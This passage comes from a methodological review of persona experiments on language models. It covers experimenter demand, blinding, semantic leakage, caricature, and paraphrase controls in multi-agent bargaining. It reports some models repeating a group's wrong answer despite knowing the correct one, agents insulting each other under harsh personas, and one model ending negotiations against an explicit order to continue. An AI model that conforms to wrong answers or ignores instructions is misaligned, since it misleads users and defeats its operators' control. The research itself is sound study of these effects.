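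The prompts do not support this, since all four specify which moves to prefer. The aggressive persona includes the order "Prioritize capturing opponent pieces whenever possible", which is as concrete as advancing toward home. The greedy persona also changed Qwen-Plus's choices far less than the aggressive one did. When the model could either bring a piece home or capture, it brought the piece home 80% of the time with no persona and 88% with the greedy persona. The aggressive persona raised its rate of capturing in these positions from 20% to 93%.

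Claude 3.5 Haiku seemed to play less cautiously when given a cautious persona. When it could either capture or move to safety, it captured 88% of the time as a cautious player and 66% with no persona. Jain and Kumar call this a paradoxical inversion. However, all four personas raised its capture rate, to between 72% and 88%. In Llama 4 Scout and Gemma 3 12B, all four lowered the rate, including the aggressive one. In these positions, adding any persona seems to have mattered more than the persona's content, and including a control persona would have measured the effect of adding one.

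A failure to obey is not evidence of a disposition, though, because the model may be unable to carry out the order. The prompt gave the board as lists of numbers and left the models to work out which moves were legal, and Qwen-2.5-7B chose an illegal move about 40% of the time. A model with this difficulty may not find a capture even when told to make one. Testing a direct order with no personality attached, such as telling a model never to accept an offer, would show how much obedience to expect in a given task. Without that comparison, a weak persona effect does not prove that the prompt contained no order.

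### Guessing what the experimenter wants

A prompt that contains no instruction can still reveal the researcher's hypothesis. Psychologists have worried about such hints since Orne's 1962 paper, and economists have developed a way to limit their effect on results.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, start from a subject who cares about the payoffs but also wants to please the experimenter, perhaps out of kindness, conformity or a wish to contribute to science. The measured effect of a treatment then has two parts:

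measured effect = (a₁ − a₀) + (d₁ − d₀)

Here a₁ and a₀ are the choices the subject would make with and without the treatment if pleasing the experimenter did not matter. Demand adds distortions d₁ and d₀ in the two conditions. If d₁ and d₀ are equal, they cancel out, and the measured effect is correct.

Demand effects need not be equal across conditions. In the paper's example, a participant decides how much of $10 to give to a stranger, and would naturally give $4 whether or not the stranger knows about the decision. When the stranger knows, the participant guesses that the experimenter wants generosity and gives $5. When the stranger does not know, the participant guesses that the experimenter wants selfishness and gives nothing. The experiment finds an effect of −$5 that is due entirely to demand.

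In a persona experiment the distortions are unlikely to cancel, because the treatment describes a personality. This description gives a strong hint about the study's purpose that is mostly or entirely missing from the control condition.

de Quidt and colleagues deal with the problem by creating demand on purpose. Some participants read that they will do the researchers a favor by choosing a higher action than they normally would, such as working harder or giving more, and others read the same request for a lower one. If these requests push harder than any hint already in the design, the undistorted choice must lie between the choices they produce, a⁻ and a⁺:

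a⁻ ≤ a ≤ a⁺

Making both requests in both conditions then gives bounds on the treatment effect:

a₁⁻ − a₀⁺ ≤ a₁ − a₀ ≤ a₁⁺ − a₀⁻

In the earlier invented example, a disagreeable persona cut cooperation from 70% to 10%. If requests for less and more cooperation produce rates of 60% and 80% under the control persona, and 4% and 25% under the disagreeable one, the true effect lies between 4 − 80 = −76 and 25 − 60 = −35 percentage points, so guessing alone cannot explain the drop. If the model instead followed the requests completely, cooperating in 0% and 100% of rounds under both personas, the bounds would be −100 and +100, which is too wide to be useful.

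The researchers applied the method to 11 standard tasks with about 19,000 people. The gap between responses to the two requests ranged from about 0.25 standard deviations, in a task that paid for effort, to 1 standard deviation, when participants decided how much to return to someone who had trusted them with money. Milder wording, which only told people that the researchers expected them to do more or less than usual, produced gaps of about 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations. Only around 5% of participants did the opposite of what they were asked. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* (de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2026), a review of the later evidence, concludes that demand has limited potential impact and that good design is normally enough to deal with it.

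These results are only modestly reassuring for research on language models. People bring their own preferences to a game, and these compete with any wish to please. A chat model has been trained to do what a prompt asks, and it may have no strong preference that competes with a request. This training is probably a better reason to doubt that the human results carry over than the fact that models play for hypothetical points, since the 2017 experiments found little difference in people's sensitivity to demand between real and hypothetical payoffs. The effect of training is likely to vary from model to model, so researchers would have to measure it in each one.

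The bounding method is easy to use on a model, because it only requires adding a sentence to the prompt. The milder wording is probably better, because directly asking for a favor may produce bounds of −100 to +100, which are useless. The method limits only the distortion from answers fitted to what the experimenter seems to want, and it counts everything else in the prompt as part of the treatment. If the persona amounts to an order not to cooperate, the effect of that order stays inside the bounds, so a researcher could rule out guessing and still be measuring obedience to an instruction.

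### Naming the experiment

Half of the prompts in Bose's benchmark name the classic experiment that the model is taking part in. The name does not state the expected result, but a model trained on psychology textbooks can infer it. Conformity jumped for gpt-oss-120B when the prompt named the Asch experiment, but the other results varied.

Each row below gives the size of an effect in a model with no persona. Conformity is the share of critical trials in which the model repeated the group's wrong answer. Framing is how much more often the model chose a sure outcome over a gamble when the prompt described the results as gains rather than losses. Anchoring is how far an estimate moved toward an arbitrary number in the prompt, where 1 means the model copied it. Sunk cost is how much more often the model continued a failing project after earlier investment.

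| Effect | Experiment not named | Experiment named | People (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.00 | 0.83 | 0.37 |
| Framing | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.50 |
| Anchoring, general knowledge | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Anchoring, invented quantities | 0.95 | 1.01 | 0.49 |
| Sunk cost | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 |

The conformity and framing effects look like the model producing behavior that the prompt requested. In some conformity trials, the model wrote the correct length of the line and then wrote that it would follow the group. Both effects were larger than in people, as one might expect if the model had learned the textbook result and nothing kept it from exaggerating the effect.

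When Bose replaced the well-known framing problem about a disease outbreak with invented scenarios, the effect of naming the experiment grew to 0.79. If the model had only memorized the textbook numbers, the effect should have been smaller. The model may instead have learned in general terms what a framing experiment is supposed to find. But each version used a single scenario, so the growth could be due to the particular wording.

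When the prompt named the experiment, the disagreeable persona reversed the framing effect, to −0.32, so the model chose the sure outcome less often when the prompt described gains. One possible reason is that the model could predict the expected answer and, playing a character who is comfortable disagreeing with others, gave the opposite one. If so, the reversal came from the model's prediction about the experiment and had little to do with the persona's attitude to risk.

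Llama 3.3 70B followed the group in 0.4% of trials when the prompt named the Asch experiment, and in 46.2% when it also included the agreeable persona. When strings of invented symbols replaced the lines, the rate fell to 3.8%. The apparent effect of agreeableness therefore depended on the original Asch materials, or at least on easier materials, since the Llama models made more mistakes with the symbols even when no group was present.

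Sunk cost is hard to explain with a general theory of guessing, because it is as famous as the other effects, yet naming it changed nothing. The prompts did state that abandoning the project was more cost-effective, which may explain this, but the right answer in the Asch task was just as clear and the model still gave it up. A model that guesses the purpose of a study evidently does not always act on the guess.

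Two variations would help separate a guess about the experiment from obedience to its name. One is to give the wrong name, such as calling the conformity task an anchoring study, to see whether the model's behavior follows the name or the task. The other is to omit the name and state a hypothesis, predicting more of the behavior in some runs and less in others, using the mild wording that de Quidt and colleagues tried on people. In a persona experiment, the researchers might tell the model that they expect players with its description to cooperate more than usual. If a disagreeable persona then started to cooperate, its earlier defections would be weak evidence of a disposition.

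### What blinding costs

The usual remedy for guessing is blinding, or hiding the design and the hypothesis from the subject. Gui and Toubia (2025), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, accept that this reduces demand effects but show that it causes a different problem in simulations. A human subject's past and situation stay the same whichever treatment the subject receives. A simulated subject exists only in the prompt, and the model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out.

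Their example is the effect of price on purchases. They asked GPT-4o-mini to play a grocery store customer and varied the prices of 40 products from zero to twice the normal level. When they asked the model to fill in details missing from the prompt, a higher product price led it to give a higher price for the customer's last purchase, higher prices for competing products and a later expiration date. The experiment was meant to vary only the product's price, but it also changed what the model assumed about these other details.

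In a survey of about 1,000 Americans, people bought less as the price rose, but the model's simulated purchases first rose with the price and then fell. Gui and Toubia argue that the prompt can be read as a question about what a customer does when someone sets the price at random, or about what a customer does in a store where the price happens to be that high. In ordinary data, other things usually differ too when the price is high, so a model that answers the second question is not making a mistake.

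Stating the missing facts does not fully solve the problem. When the prompt for Coca-Cola included a competitor's price, the simulated customers bought the product if it cost no more than the competitor's and refused if it cost more. Real shoppers are less attentive to a competitor's price, so mentioning it in the prompt had given it too much weight.

Gui and Toubia therefore recommend unblinding. They revised the prompt to tell the model that the price is drawn at random and to give the range. This reduced the error in predicted purchases in every GPT model they tested, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o-mini, the average gap between the predicted and actual probability of a purchase fell from 0.53 to 0.40, which is still a poor forecast. The revised prompt also changed the model's role from a customer to an expert predicting what a customer would do, which may account for some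 of the gain.

Persona experiments face the same dilemma. Under a blinded prompt, a model told it is disagreeable may also assume a more hostile opponent or a different kind of situation, so its choices would reflect more than the trait. Telling the model that its description was drawn at random might prevent this without revealing which result the researchers expect, but it would make it obvious that the study is about personality. The change of role also matters. A social scientist forecasting what people would do can reasonably ask a model for a prediction, but an engineer needs to know how an agent with a given persona will act, and a deployed agent is not told that its personality was drawn at random.

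## The view that words and stereotypes do the work

The words in a persona description could change a model's choices even if the model doesn't treat them as instructions or take on a general disposition. They may make related words more likely in the answer, which is called lexical leakage, or call up a stock character, which is called caricature.

### Leakage from unrelated words

The clearest evidence that words alone can steer a model comes from prompts in which the word should be irrelevant. In *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?*, Gonen, Blevins and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4o the prompt "He likes yellow. He works as a", and the model answered "school bus driver". They call this semantic leakage, in which a word's meaning influences the output more than one would expect in natural text. The leaked meaning can also be one that the prompt doesn't use. After a sentence about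 a woman who "got cold feet" before speaking, GPT-4o wrote that she had hurt her ankle the next day, though the phrase can't be read as an instruction to mention ankles.

To measure leakage, the researchers wrote 109 test prompts and matched each with a control. The control might be "His favorite food is", while the test prompt adds an unrelated concept: "He likes koalas. His favorite food is". The model completes both. The researchers then measure how close each completion is in meaning to "koalas", using embeddings, which represent texts as lists of numbers so that similar texts have similar numbers. Each pair gets a score:

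- 1 if the test completion is closer to the concept than the control completion is
- 0 if the control completion is closer
- 0.5 if they are equally close

The leak rate is the average score as a percentage, so a model with no leakage should get about 50%. All 13 models, from the GPT and Llama families, had rates between 61% and 86% on each of three similarity measures. The rate measures how often completions move toward the concept, not how far, so it can't be converted into an expected change in cooperation.

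Llama models trained to follow instructions leaked more than their base models. On one measure, the rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 69.6% to 78.1%. This weakens an argument for the instruction view based on the finding by Serapio-García and colleagues that only instruction-tuned models gave valid personality scores. Obedience may explain that finding, but greater sensitivity to associations could also have contributed.

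Newer models still leak information from their prompts into their writing. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. The same model then saw two stories and had to pick the one written with a given secret. Claude Opus 4.6 picked correctly 78% of the time, although no story contained its secret word. In one story, the secret "violin" became "a stringed instrument, slender and elegant". Leakage in this task increased with model size. Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters showed none, while a 70-billion-parameter version reached 84% accuracy.

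Telling a model to disregard the loaded words would therefore be a poor control condition. When Holtzman and West told models to avoid every theme related to the secret, most strayed so far from it that the guesser usually picked the wrong story. *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) reports that models told to avoid a concept rarely mentioned it but still wrote text closer to it than models that had never seen it.

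However, leakage disappeared when Holtzman and West asked for short jokes, because several models told the same stock joke whatever the secret was. A move in a game is also a short answer, and a model that strongly prefers one move may be just as hard to shift. Leakage should matter most when the model is close to indifferent between moves, or when a move's name is related to a word in the persona. It is a less convincing explanation for a model that goes from nearly always cooperating to never cooperating, especially if the moves have neutral names.

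### The same words about someone else

The school bus driver could be a guess about a person, since someone who likes yellow may be slightly more likely to enjoy driving a yellow bus. In *Guilt by Association*, Chen, West and Gonen (2026) tested this explanation by attaching the concept to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". They used 246 concept prompts and nine models, mostly small open ones. Every model still leaked, and four leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person.

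In a second experiment, on gender stereotypes, the models read that someone had either shopped at a cosmetics store or merely walked past it, then guessed the person's gender. Passing a place or thing associated with women raised the share of "female" answers from 14.2% to 34.8%. Across all concepts, proximity produced a shift 73% as large as direct involvement did. In four base models, whose probabilities the researchers could read, direct involvement raised the log-odds of the stereotyped gender by an average of 0.81 and proximity by 0.66, which multiplies the odds by about 2.2 and 1.9.

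Some of this may be reasonable interpretation, since a writer who mentions Henry's koalas just before Michael's food presumably has a reason, and a human reader might look for one too. Either way, the result is troubling for persona experiments, because the words affect answers about someone they don't describe.

This suggests a simple control in which the trait words stay in the prompt but describe a bystander. The prompt would then neither tell the model to be selfish nor describe it as selfish, but the words could still affect its choices by association. In a prisoner's dilemma, for example, the prompt could describe the model as a helpful assistant and add that Dana, who is not playing and will never learn the result, is "very unkind, very uncooperative, very selfish".

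Suppose the model cooperates 70% of the time when the prompt describes Dana neutrally, 55% when it describes her as disagreeable, and 10% when it applies the disagreeable description to the model itself. Then 15 of the 60 points, a quarter of the effect, occur even though the prompt never assigns the trait to the model. The comparison needs the neutral description of Dana because mentioning any third person might change the answers.

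The control works only if Dana is not the opponent, since defecting against a selfish opponent is sensible. The description could also reveal that the study is about selfishness, so a drop might come from the model guessing the study's purpose rather than from word association. The control also doesn't rule out caricature. If the model plays a villain only when the villain is its own character, describing a bystander as selfish will have no effect, but the persona result will still be a stereotype. Chen and colleagues tested neither games nor personality descriptions, so their figure of 73% can't be used to predict the control's result in a persona experiment.

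### Questionnaires that repeat the persona

Shared wording is also a problem for questionnaires used as manipulation checks. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) asked five models to describe the person behind each of 826 sets of simulated answers to the EPQR-A, a personality test with 24 yes-or-no questions. The descriptions often repeated the test's wording. One character "rarely stays in the background during social occasions", while the test asks, "Do you tend to keep in the background on social occasions?" Another was "always practicing what they preach", which is nearly the wording of the last question.

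The models then retook the test as these characters, and their scores closely matched the originals. GPT-4o's average extraversion score was 2.16 out of 6, compared with 2.26 in the original answers. Because the descriptions were so close to the questions, a good match shows little more than that the model can find the answer in its prompt.

A second questionnaire should be a better check, so the models also completed the 44-item Big Five Inventory (BFI). The table gives correlations between the BFI and the EPQR-A. The EPQR-A measures psychoticism, which is associated with aggression and antisocial behavior. The BFI has no scale for psychoticism, but the researchers expected it to correlate with low agreeableness.

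| Model | Extraversion on both tests | Neuroticism on both tests | Psychoticism and agreeableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.96 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.99 | 0.91 | −0.05 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.98 | 0.93 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.93 | −0.04 |

Amidei and colleagues see the high correlations as a sign that the models had taken on the traits at a deeper level. But the two tests share vocabulary as well as traits. The EPQR-A includes the question "Are you a talkative person?" and the BFI includes the description "is talkative". The expected correlation did not appear when the model had to infer that an antisocial character would also be disagreeable. This fits the word view, but the evidence is weak because the psychoticism scale is unreliable in people too, and the characters' agreeableness scores varied too little to show much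 correlation.

Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested the role of wording more directly. They rewrote all 84 items of the BFI and the PVQ-40 (a questionnaire that measures ten values, such as power and benevolence) to make it less obvious what each item measures. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say".

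Eight open models answered both versions. The researchers measured consistency with eta-squared (η²), the share of the variation in item scores that depends on which trait or value an item belongs to. If a model gave every extraversion item one score, every agreeableness item another, and so on, η² would be 1.

| Questionnaire | Original items | Rewritten items | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
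| BFI-44 (traits) | 0.49 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| PVQ-40 (values) | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.23 |

Consistency on the BFI fell in all eight models. On the PVQ-40 it fell in only five, and the average drop could be due to chance (p = 0.078). The rewriting may have done less to hide what the PVQ-40 items measure. When the researchers asked the models what each item measured, the models' score (where 1 is perfect) fell from 0.85 to 0.68 for the BFI, but only from 0.70 to 0.63 for the PVQ-40.

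Concrete behaviors may also vary more independently than adjectives do. A talkative person might still stop talking when everyone else has run out of things to say. This could explain part of the drop without any role for hidden cues, and giving the rewritten items to people would show how large that part is.

The comparison between base and instruction-tuned models is harder to explain this way. Across four pairs of models, instruction tuning raised average consistency on the original PVQ-40 from 0.42 to 0.61, but consistency on the rewritten items stayed at about 0.45. Instruction tuning apparently made the models more consistent mainly on questions whose subject was recognizable. However, four pairs is a small sample, and Song and colleagues found no similar pattern for the BFI.

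### From stereotype to caricature

A stereotype adds details the prompt never mentioned. Amidei and colleagues changed the test answers so that every character had the highest possible psychoticism score. The share of characters described as non-binary then rose from 29% to 89% in GPT-4o and from 3% to 97% in Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The share of GPT-4o's characters with progressive politics rose from 35% to 98%. The questions may explain part of the political shift, since one is about whether marriage is old-fashioned and "should be done away with". But none of the questions is about gender identity, and the researchers know of no literature linking it to psychoticism. The other three models produced almost no non-binary characters in either condition, so the stereotype depends on the model.

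Caricature is narrower than stereotype. In *CoMPosT*, Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) borrow a definition from the theory of drawing, in which a caricature must individuate its subject, by picking out features that distinguish it from others, and exaggerate those features. People with different backgrounds do hold different opinions, so a persona that affects an answer is not automatically a caricature. It becomes one when the persona's typical features displace a meaningful response to the topic.

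Cheng and colleagues turned this definition into a measurement with three steps:

1. Collect two sets of default texts. One comes from a prompt with a topic but no particular persona, such as "a person" commenting on computers. The other comes from a prompt with the persona but no topic.
2. Test for individuation. A classifier, which is a program that learns to sort texts into groups, tries to tell the persona's comments on the topic from those of "a person". If it does no better than chance, the persona has made no detectable difference and cannot be a caricature.
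3. Test for exaggeration. The researchers find the words that most distinguish the two sets of default texts and use their embeddings to draw a line from "typical of the topic" to "typical of the persona". They then measure where the persona's comments on the topic fall along that line.

The exaggeration score is

exaggeration = (s − g) / (p − g)

Here, s is the average position of the texts being tested, g is the position of comments by "a person" on the same topic, and p is the position of the persona's texts with no topic. If g = −0.20, p = 0.30 and s = 0.10, the score is 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.6. A score of 0 means that the texts resemble comments by "a person" on the topic, and a score of 1 means that they resemble the persona's texts with no topic.

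In 2023, the researchers applied this method to GPT-4 with 15 personas based on race, gender, age and politics. The classifier could distinguish every persona from the default. In simulated forum posts, exaggeration was highest for the non-binary, Black, Hispanic, Middle-Eastern and conservative personas. For instance, the non-binary persona's posts on computers and electronics were mostly about identity. Exaggeration was also higher for broad topics such as health than for specific ones, and it fell as the researchers made the health topic more specific.

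The method can miss stereotypes. GPT-4's simulated women had low scores, yet some of them wrote enthusiastically about vacuum cleaners. If a stereotype appears across all topics, the persona may not look exaggerated on any one topic.

Personality experiments usually measure choices instead of text, but researchers could make a similar comparison. They could ask a disagreeable persona to choose between cooperating and defecting with no payoffs in the prompt, then add payoffs that make cooperation more or less attractive. If adding payoffs never changes its choices, the character is determining them regardless of the situation. The AI-race companies in the experiment by Pham and colleagues may have been caricatures in this sense, because their choices depended far more on the persona than on the actual risk. A direct order would produce the same insensitivity, but a stock character also brings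 extra behavior with it. A daring one, for example, might even pick the brighter phone case. The finding about broad topics is also concerning, because a bare table of payoffs gives a model little besides the persona to respond to.

Later studies disagree about whether fuller descriptions help. *Scaling Law in LLM Simulated Personality* (2025) found that more detailed and realistic profiles brought simulated personality scores closer to human norms, and it attributes most reported problems to a lack of detail. Bhattacharyya and Singla (2026), in *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?*, found that more complex personas became harder to tell apart, both in the models' internal activity and in their behavior. These results are partly compatible, because if short personas exaggerate the differences between people, added detail could make characters both more similar and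 more realistic. But greater realism cannot fully explain the similarity, since Bhattacharyya and Singla also found that detail often made simulations less accurate and failed to preserve disagreements between human groups.

The consequences can extend beyond single answers. *From Caricature to Collective Artifact* (2026) put caricatured personas into simulated social networks and traced polarization in those networks to how the personas were built.

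### Effects larger than any in people

Exaggeration should also show in the size of an effect. *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) combined 770 studies of people playing six economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and found that correlations between 51 traits and generous or cooperative play ranged from −0.18 to 0.26. *Prosocial Personality Traits Differentially Predict Egalitarianism, Generosity, and Reciprocity in Economic Games* reports an average correlation of 0.20 between agreeableness and giving in the dictator game, where one player decides how much money to give to another. That is ordinary for personality research, but it means agreeableness accounts for only about 4% of the variation in giving. The correlation of 0.55 in Hishiki and colleagues' simulation is more than twice any in the meta-analysis.

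A direct comparison is unfair when a persona is extreme, because most people in a human sample are near the average. A rough calculation can adjust for this. If about half of all choices are cooperative, their standard deviation is 0.5, and a correlation of 0.20 implies this change for each standard deviation of agreeableness:

0.20 × 0.5 = 0.10, or 10 percentage points

Someone two standard deviations below average in agreeableness, lower than about 98% of people, would then cooperate about 20 points less often than an average person and about 40 points less often than someone two standard deviations above average. A persona that lowers cooperation from 70% to 10%, a drop of 60 points, has a much larger effect than human agreeableness would predict even for a very disagreeable person.

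Researchers can also make the comparison fair by design. *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) studied simulated disputes between buyers and sellers, and drew the models' personality profiles from the distribution found among human participants. If an effect is still much larger in the models than in people, extreme personas can't be the cause.

Larger effects might also appear when a model imitates a trait faithfully, because a model with a fixed prompt may be more consistent than people are. Thielmann and colleagues cite correlations of about 0.70 to 0.80 between a person's choices in the same game on different occasions, and about 0.40 between choices in different games. A model whose persona stays in the prompt has no mood or outside life to add noise to its choices.

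Models also exaggerate effects that have nothing to do with personality. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a review of attempts to validate simulations, describes two sets of studies in which effects in models and people correlated at roughly 0.85 and 0.5, but the models overestimated the human effects. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026) cites replications in which GPT-4 reproduced 73% to 81% of published main effects, but models also produced significant effects where the original studies had found none. In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks* (2026), the association between believing misinformation and sharing it was much stronger among simulated respondents than real ones, and the simulated respondents' answers were much easier to predict from their characteristics.

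The same inflation appears when personas answer questionnaires. Song and colleagues gave models demographic personas, such as a right-wing person or someone over 80, and compared the resulting changes in values with differences between real groups in a European survey. The changes usually went in the right direction but were 3 to 3.5 times as large as the real differences.

A very large effect is therefore a reason to doubt that a model is imitating people accurately, but it has several possible causes: leakage, caricature, obedience, or a real disposition that the prompt has set far outside the human range.

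### Could the association be the trait?

A defender of the trait view can accept most of this evidence but question whether it counts against traits. A language model learns about people from text, so whatever it has in place of agreeableness must come from associations between descriptions of people and their behavior. The Big Five itself began as a pattern among adjectives used to describe people. The defender can therefore argue that the link between "selfish" and taking the larger share is part of what the model has learned about selfishness, and that dismissing it as a mere association would rule out any trait a model could have.

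Research on persona vectors, which are directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to traits, gives the reply some support. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) looks for these vectors by contrasting two descriptions of the same character, Alex. In the one written for sycophancy, every opinion he forms "evaporates the moment he senses disagreement", while in the other he values intellectual honesty. The model then continues scenarios on many topics. A pattern that appears across all these topics is unlikely to depend on the vocabulary of any one of them, although it began with a description in words.

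Evidence also suggests that some links between language and personality are spread widely through a text. *LEX-EC* (Harbison and Goel, 2026) had GPT-5.4-mini judge the personalities of 2,468 essay writers, first from the full essays and then from versions that kept mainly grammatical words and words about emotion and thinking. For agreeableness, the correlation between these judgments and the writers' own test results stayed at 0.15. For conscientiousness, it fell from 0.22 to 0.12, so those judgments relied more on what people wrote about. These correlations are small, and recognizing a trait in someone's writing is different from acting on it in a game.

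The reply is right that an association can be part of a trait. But a trait has to belong to someone, and the models that gave Michael a koala's diet because Henry likes koalas did not keep the two people separate. The bystander control is a fair test because it lets the model build its idea of an uncooperative person entirely from associations. It requires only that this idea affect the player's choices when it describes the player but not when it describes Dana.

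## Does the effect survive a change of wording?

If a persona changes choices through its particular words, describing the same person in different words should weaken the effect. Keluskar and colleagues tested this on teams of AI agents. The effect usually shrank but rarely disappeared. This result depends heavily on whether their two descriptions are of the same person.

### Disagreeable teams, described in two ways

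Keluskar and colleagues used three tasks from the MultiAgentBench benchmark. In one, three agents wrote a computer game together. In another, five agents discussed a scientific topic and developed a research idea. In the third, a buyer and a seller negotiated over a consumer product, and each could make an offer, accept one or end the talks. In the main experiments, every agent in a team had the same persona.

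The harsh prompt was the low-agreeableness description, which used seven adjectives, from "very unkind" to "very unsympathetic". The neutral paraphrase was "You are direct, candid, independent-minded, skeptical of consensus, and prefer efficiency over diplomacy."

The table shows how many of the 100 negotiations in each condition ended in agreement. The last column gives the share of the drop that neutral wording removes. For GPT-4o, the harsh prompt lowered agreement from 37% to 1%, a drop of 36 points. Agreement was 16% with the neutral prompt, so neutral wording removed 15 of those 36 points, or 42%.

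| Model | No persona | Harsh adjectives | Neutral paraphrase | Share of drop removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 1% | 16% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 18% | 0% | 7% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 31% | 0% | 10% | 32% |

More than half of the drop therefore remained in every model, but the shares are rough. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-4o's 16% is 10% to 24%, so its share could be anywhere from 25% to 64% even if the other two rates are exact. Another table in the paper gives Claude's baseline as 40%, which would lower Claude's share to 25%.

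The size of the wording effect also depends on the measure. On the log-odds scale, the harsh prompt moved GPT-4o by −4.06 and the neutral one by −1.13, so neutral wording removed 72% of the effect instead of 42%. The harsh adjectives may have pushed the model far past the point where it stops making deals, which percentages can't show because agreement can't fall below zero.

In the research task, an AI judge counted how many milestones each team reached:

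| Model | No persona | Harsh adjectives | Neutral paraphrase | Share of drop removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10.5 | 3.5 | 8.9 | 77% |
| Grok-3 | 17.0 | 11.8 | 12.4 | 11% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 9.8 | 5.8 | 6.1 | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 10.5 | 10.8 | 12.8 | no drop |

Without the harsh words, most of GPT-4o's decline disappeared, but Grok-3 and DeepSeek did almost as badly. DeepSeek recovered 39% of its drop in bargaining but only 7% in research, so a researcher can't measure the effect of wording on one task and assume it holds for the same model on another. In coding, the harsh adjectives significantly reduced milestones only in Grok-3, so there was little effect for a paraphrase to remove. Keluskar and colleagues think code is protected because it has to satisfy formal rules however rudely the agents talk.

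The agents did talk rudely in at least some models. In the coding task, the share of Claude's messages that contained hostility rose from 12% to 43%, and one agent called another an "incompetent fool". GPT-4o's agents used no hostile language. The same seven adjectives evidently made Claude's agents exaggeratedly rude but GPT-4o's only curt.

Keluskar and colleagues also measured the share of the agents' communication that consisted of questions, disagreements and suggestions rather than acknowledgments. With the harsh prompt, this share was 0.93 to 0.95 in all four models. With the neutral prompt, which the researchers tested on three models, it ranged from 0.44 in Grok-3, the same as with no persona, to 0.89 in DeepSeek. They suspect that the models responded uniformly to the harsh prompt because they are all sensitive to negative language, and that real trait effects differ between models.

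The measure has a ceiling, which weakens that argument. When the researchers counted each segment of a message only once, the four models ranged from 0.63 to 0.86 under the harsh prompt, so part of the uniformity came from the original counting method.

Negative language alone is also not enough to produce the effect. Prompts built in the same way from adjectives for low conscientiousness, which are also unflattering, left GPT-4o at 0.50 and Grok-3 at 0.38, close to their baseline of 0.44. The effect of the harsh agreeableness prompt therefore depends on what its words mean as well as how unpleasant they sound.

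### An order never to accept

Telling an agent to refuse every deal would also produce an agreement rate of 0% or 1%. Keluskar and colleagues therefore added a direct-instruction control, in which they told agents to keep proposing prices but never finalize an agreement. They also recorded whether each agent moved from its opening offer.

Offer movement is useful because the order and the trait should affect it differently. The order concerns only the final step, so an obedient agent should keep revising its price as usual and then decline. A disagreeable trader dislikes giving ground, which should affect the offers as well as the final decision. The table shows how often agents moved off their opening offer:

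| Model | No persona | Harsh adjectives | Never-accept order |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95% | 90% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 88% | 47% | 87% |
| Grok-3 | 94% | 56% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | not reported | 36% | 0% |

Only GPT-4o's disagreeable agents exchanged counteroffers at close to the normal rate, although Keluskar and colleagues write this of disagreeable agents in general. DeepSeek gives the best evidence for a disposition. The order had no effect on its offers, whereas the persona nearly halved the rate at which it changed them. Grok-3 never reached an agreement, even without a persona, but its offers became more rigid with the disagreeable persona.

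GPT-4o's results are harder to interpret. Its persona agents bargained almost normally and then declined, as expected if they took "uncooperative" as an order not to close the deal. But the never-accept order changed GPT-4o's offers more than the persona did. So the persona did not work like this particular order, though GPT-4o's results still look more like obedience than DeepSeek's do. The never-accept control failed in Claude, which ended the talks at the first turn even though the order told it to keep proposing.

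The comparison rules out only one instruction as the explanation. A model could also treat "selfish" and "uncooperative" as an order to concede as little as possible, which would produce DeepSeek's pattern. Several direct orders, such as "hold out for a better price" or "change your offer only once", would make a stronger control than one. It would also help to know how often agents changed their offers under the neutral paraphrase, which doesn't tell them to be selfish or uncooperative, but the published logs cover only the harsh persona.

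### The same trait or a milder one?

Keluskar and colleagues conclude that loaded adjectives amplify the effect and that the remaining effect is due to the trait and varies by model. This follows only if the two prompts describe equally disagreeable people, which they probably don't.

Every harsh adjective comes with "very", but the paraphrase has no intensifiers and no equivalent of "selfish" or "unsympathetic". "Candid" may even suggest agreeableness, since some standard Big Five questionnaires count straightforwardness as part of that trait. A candid, independent-minded colleague could easily be generous. A milder persona should have a smaller effect even if tone made no difference, so some of the 32% to 42% in the bargaining table may reflect a change in the trait.

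An effect can also survive the paraphrase because the new wording prompts the behavior directly. "Skeptical of consensus" comes close to naming the behavior under test, since the research team had to converge on one idea and the traders had to agree on a price. Grok-3 and DeepSeek may have stayed degraded because they followed that phrase. "Prefer efficiency over diplomacy" is another possible cue, since an efficient agent might end a slow negotiation early. DeepSeek's negotiations did get shorter, from 3.1 rounds to 2.6, but GPT-4o's got longer.

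Matching the two prompts on strength would remove the first problem. The adjective method has nine levels, so researchers could give a personality questionnaire to agents at each level and find the level that matches the paraphrase's agreeableness score. Suppose it is level 4, "a bit unkind, a bit uncooperative" and so on. If GPT-4o also reaches agreement 16% of the time at that level, the tone of the words makes no difference. If it reaches agreement 5% of the time, tone accounts for the other 11 points.

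Another option is to vary the tone and the meaning separately, with descriptions such as these:

| | Flattering words | Unflattering words |
|---|---|---|
| Rarely gives ground | firm, self-reliant | stubborn, selfish |
| Often gives ground | generous, easygoing | gullible, weak-willed |

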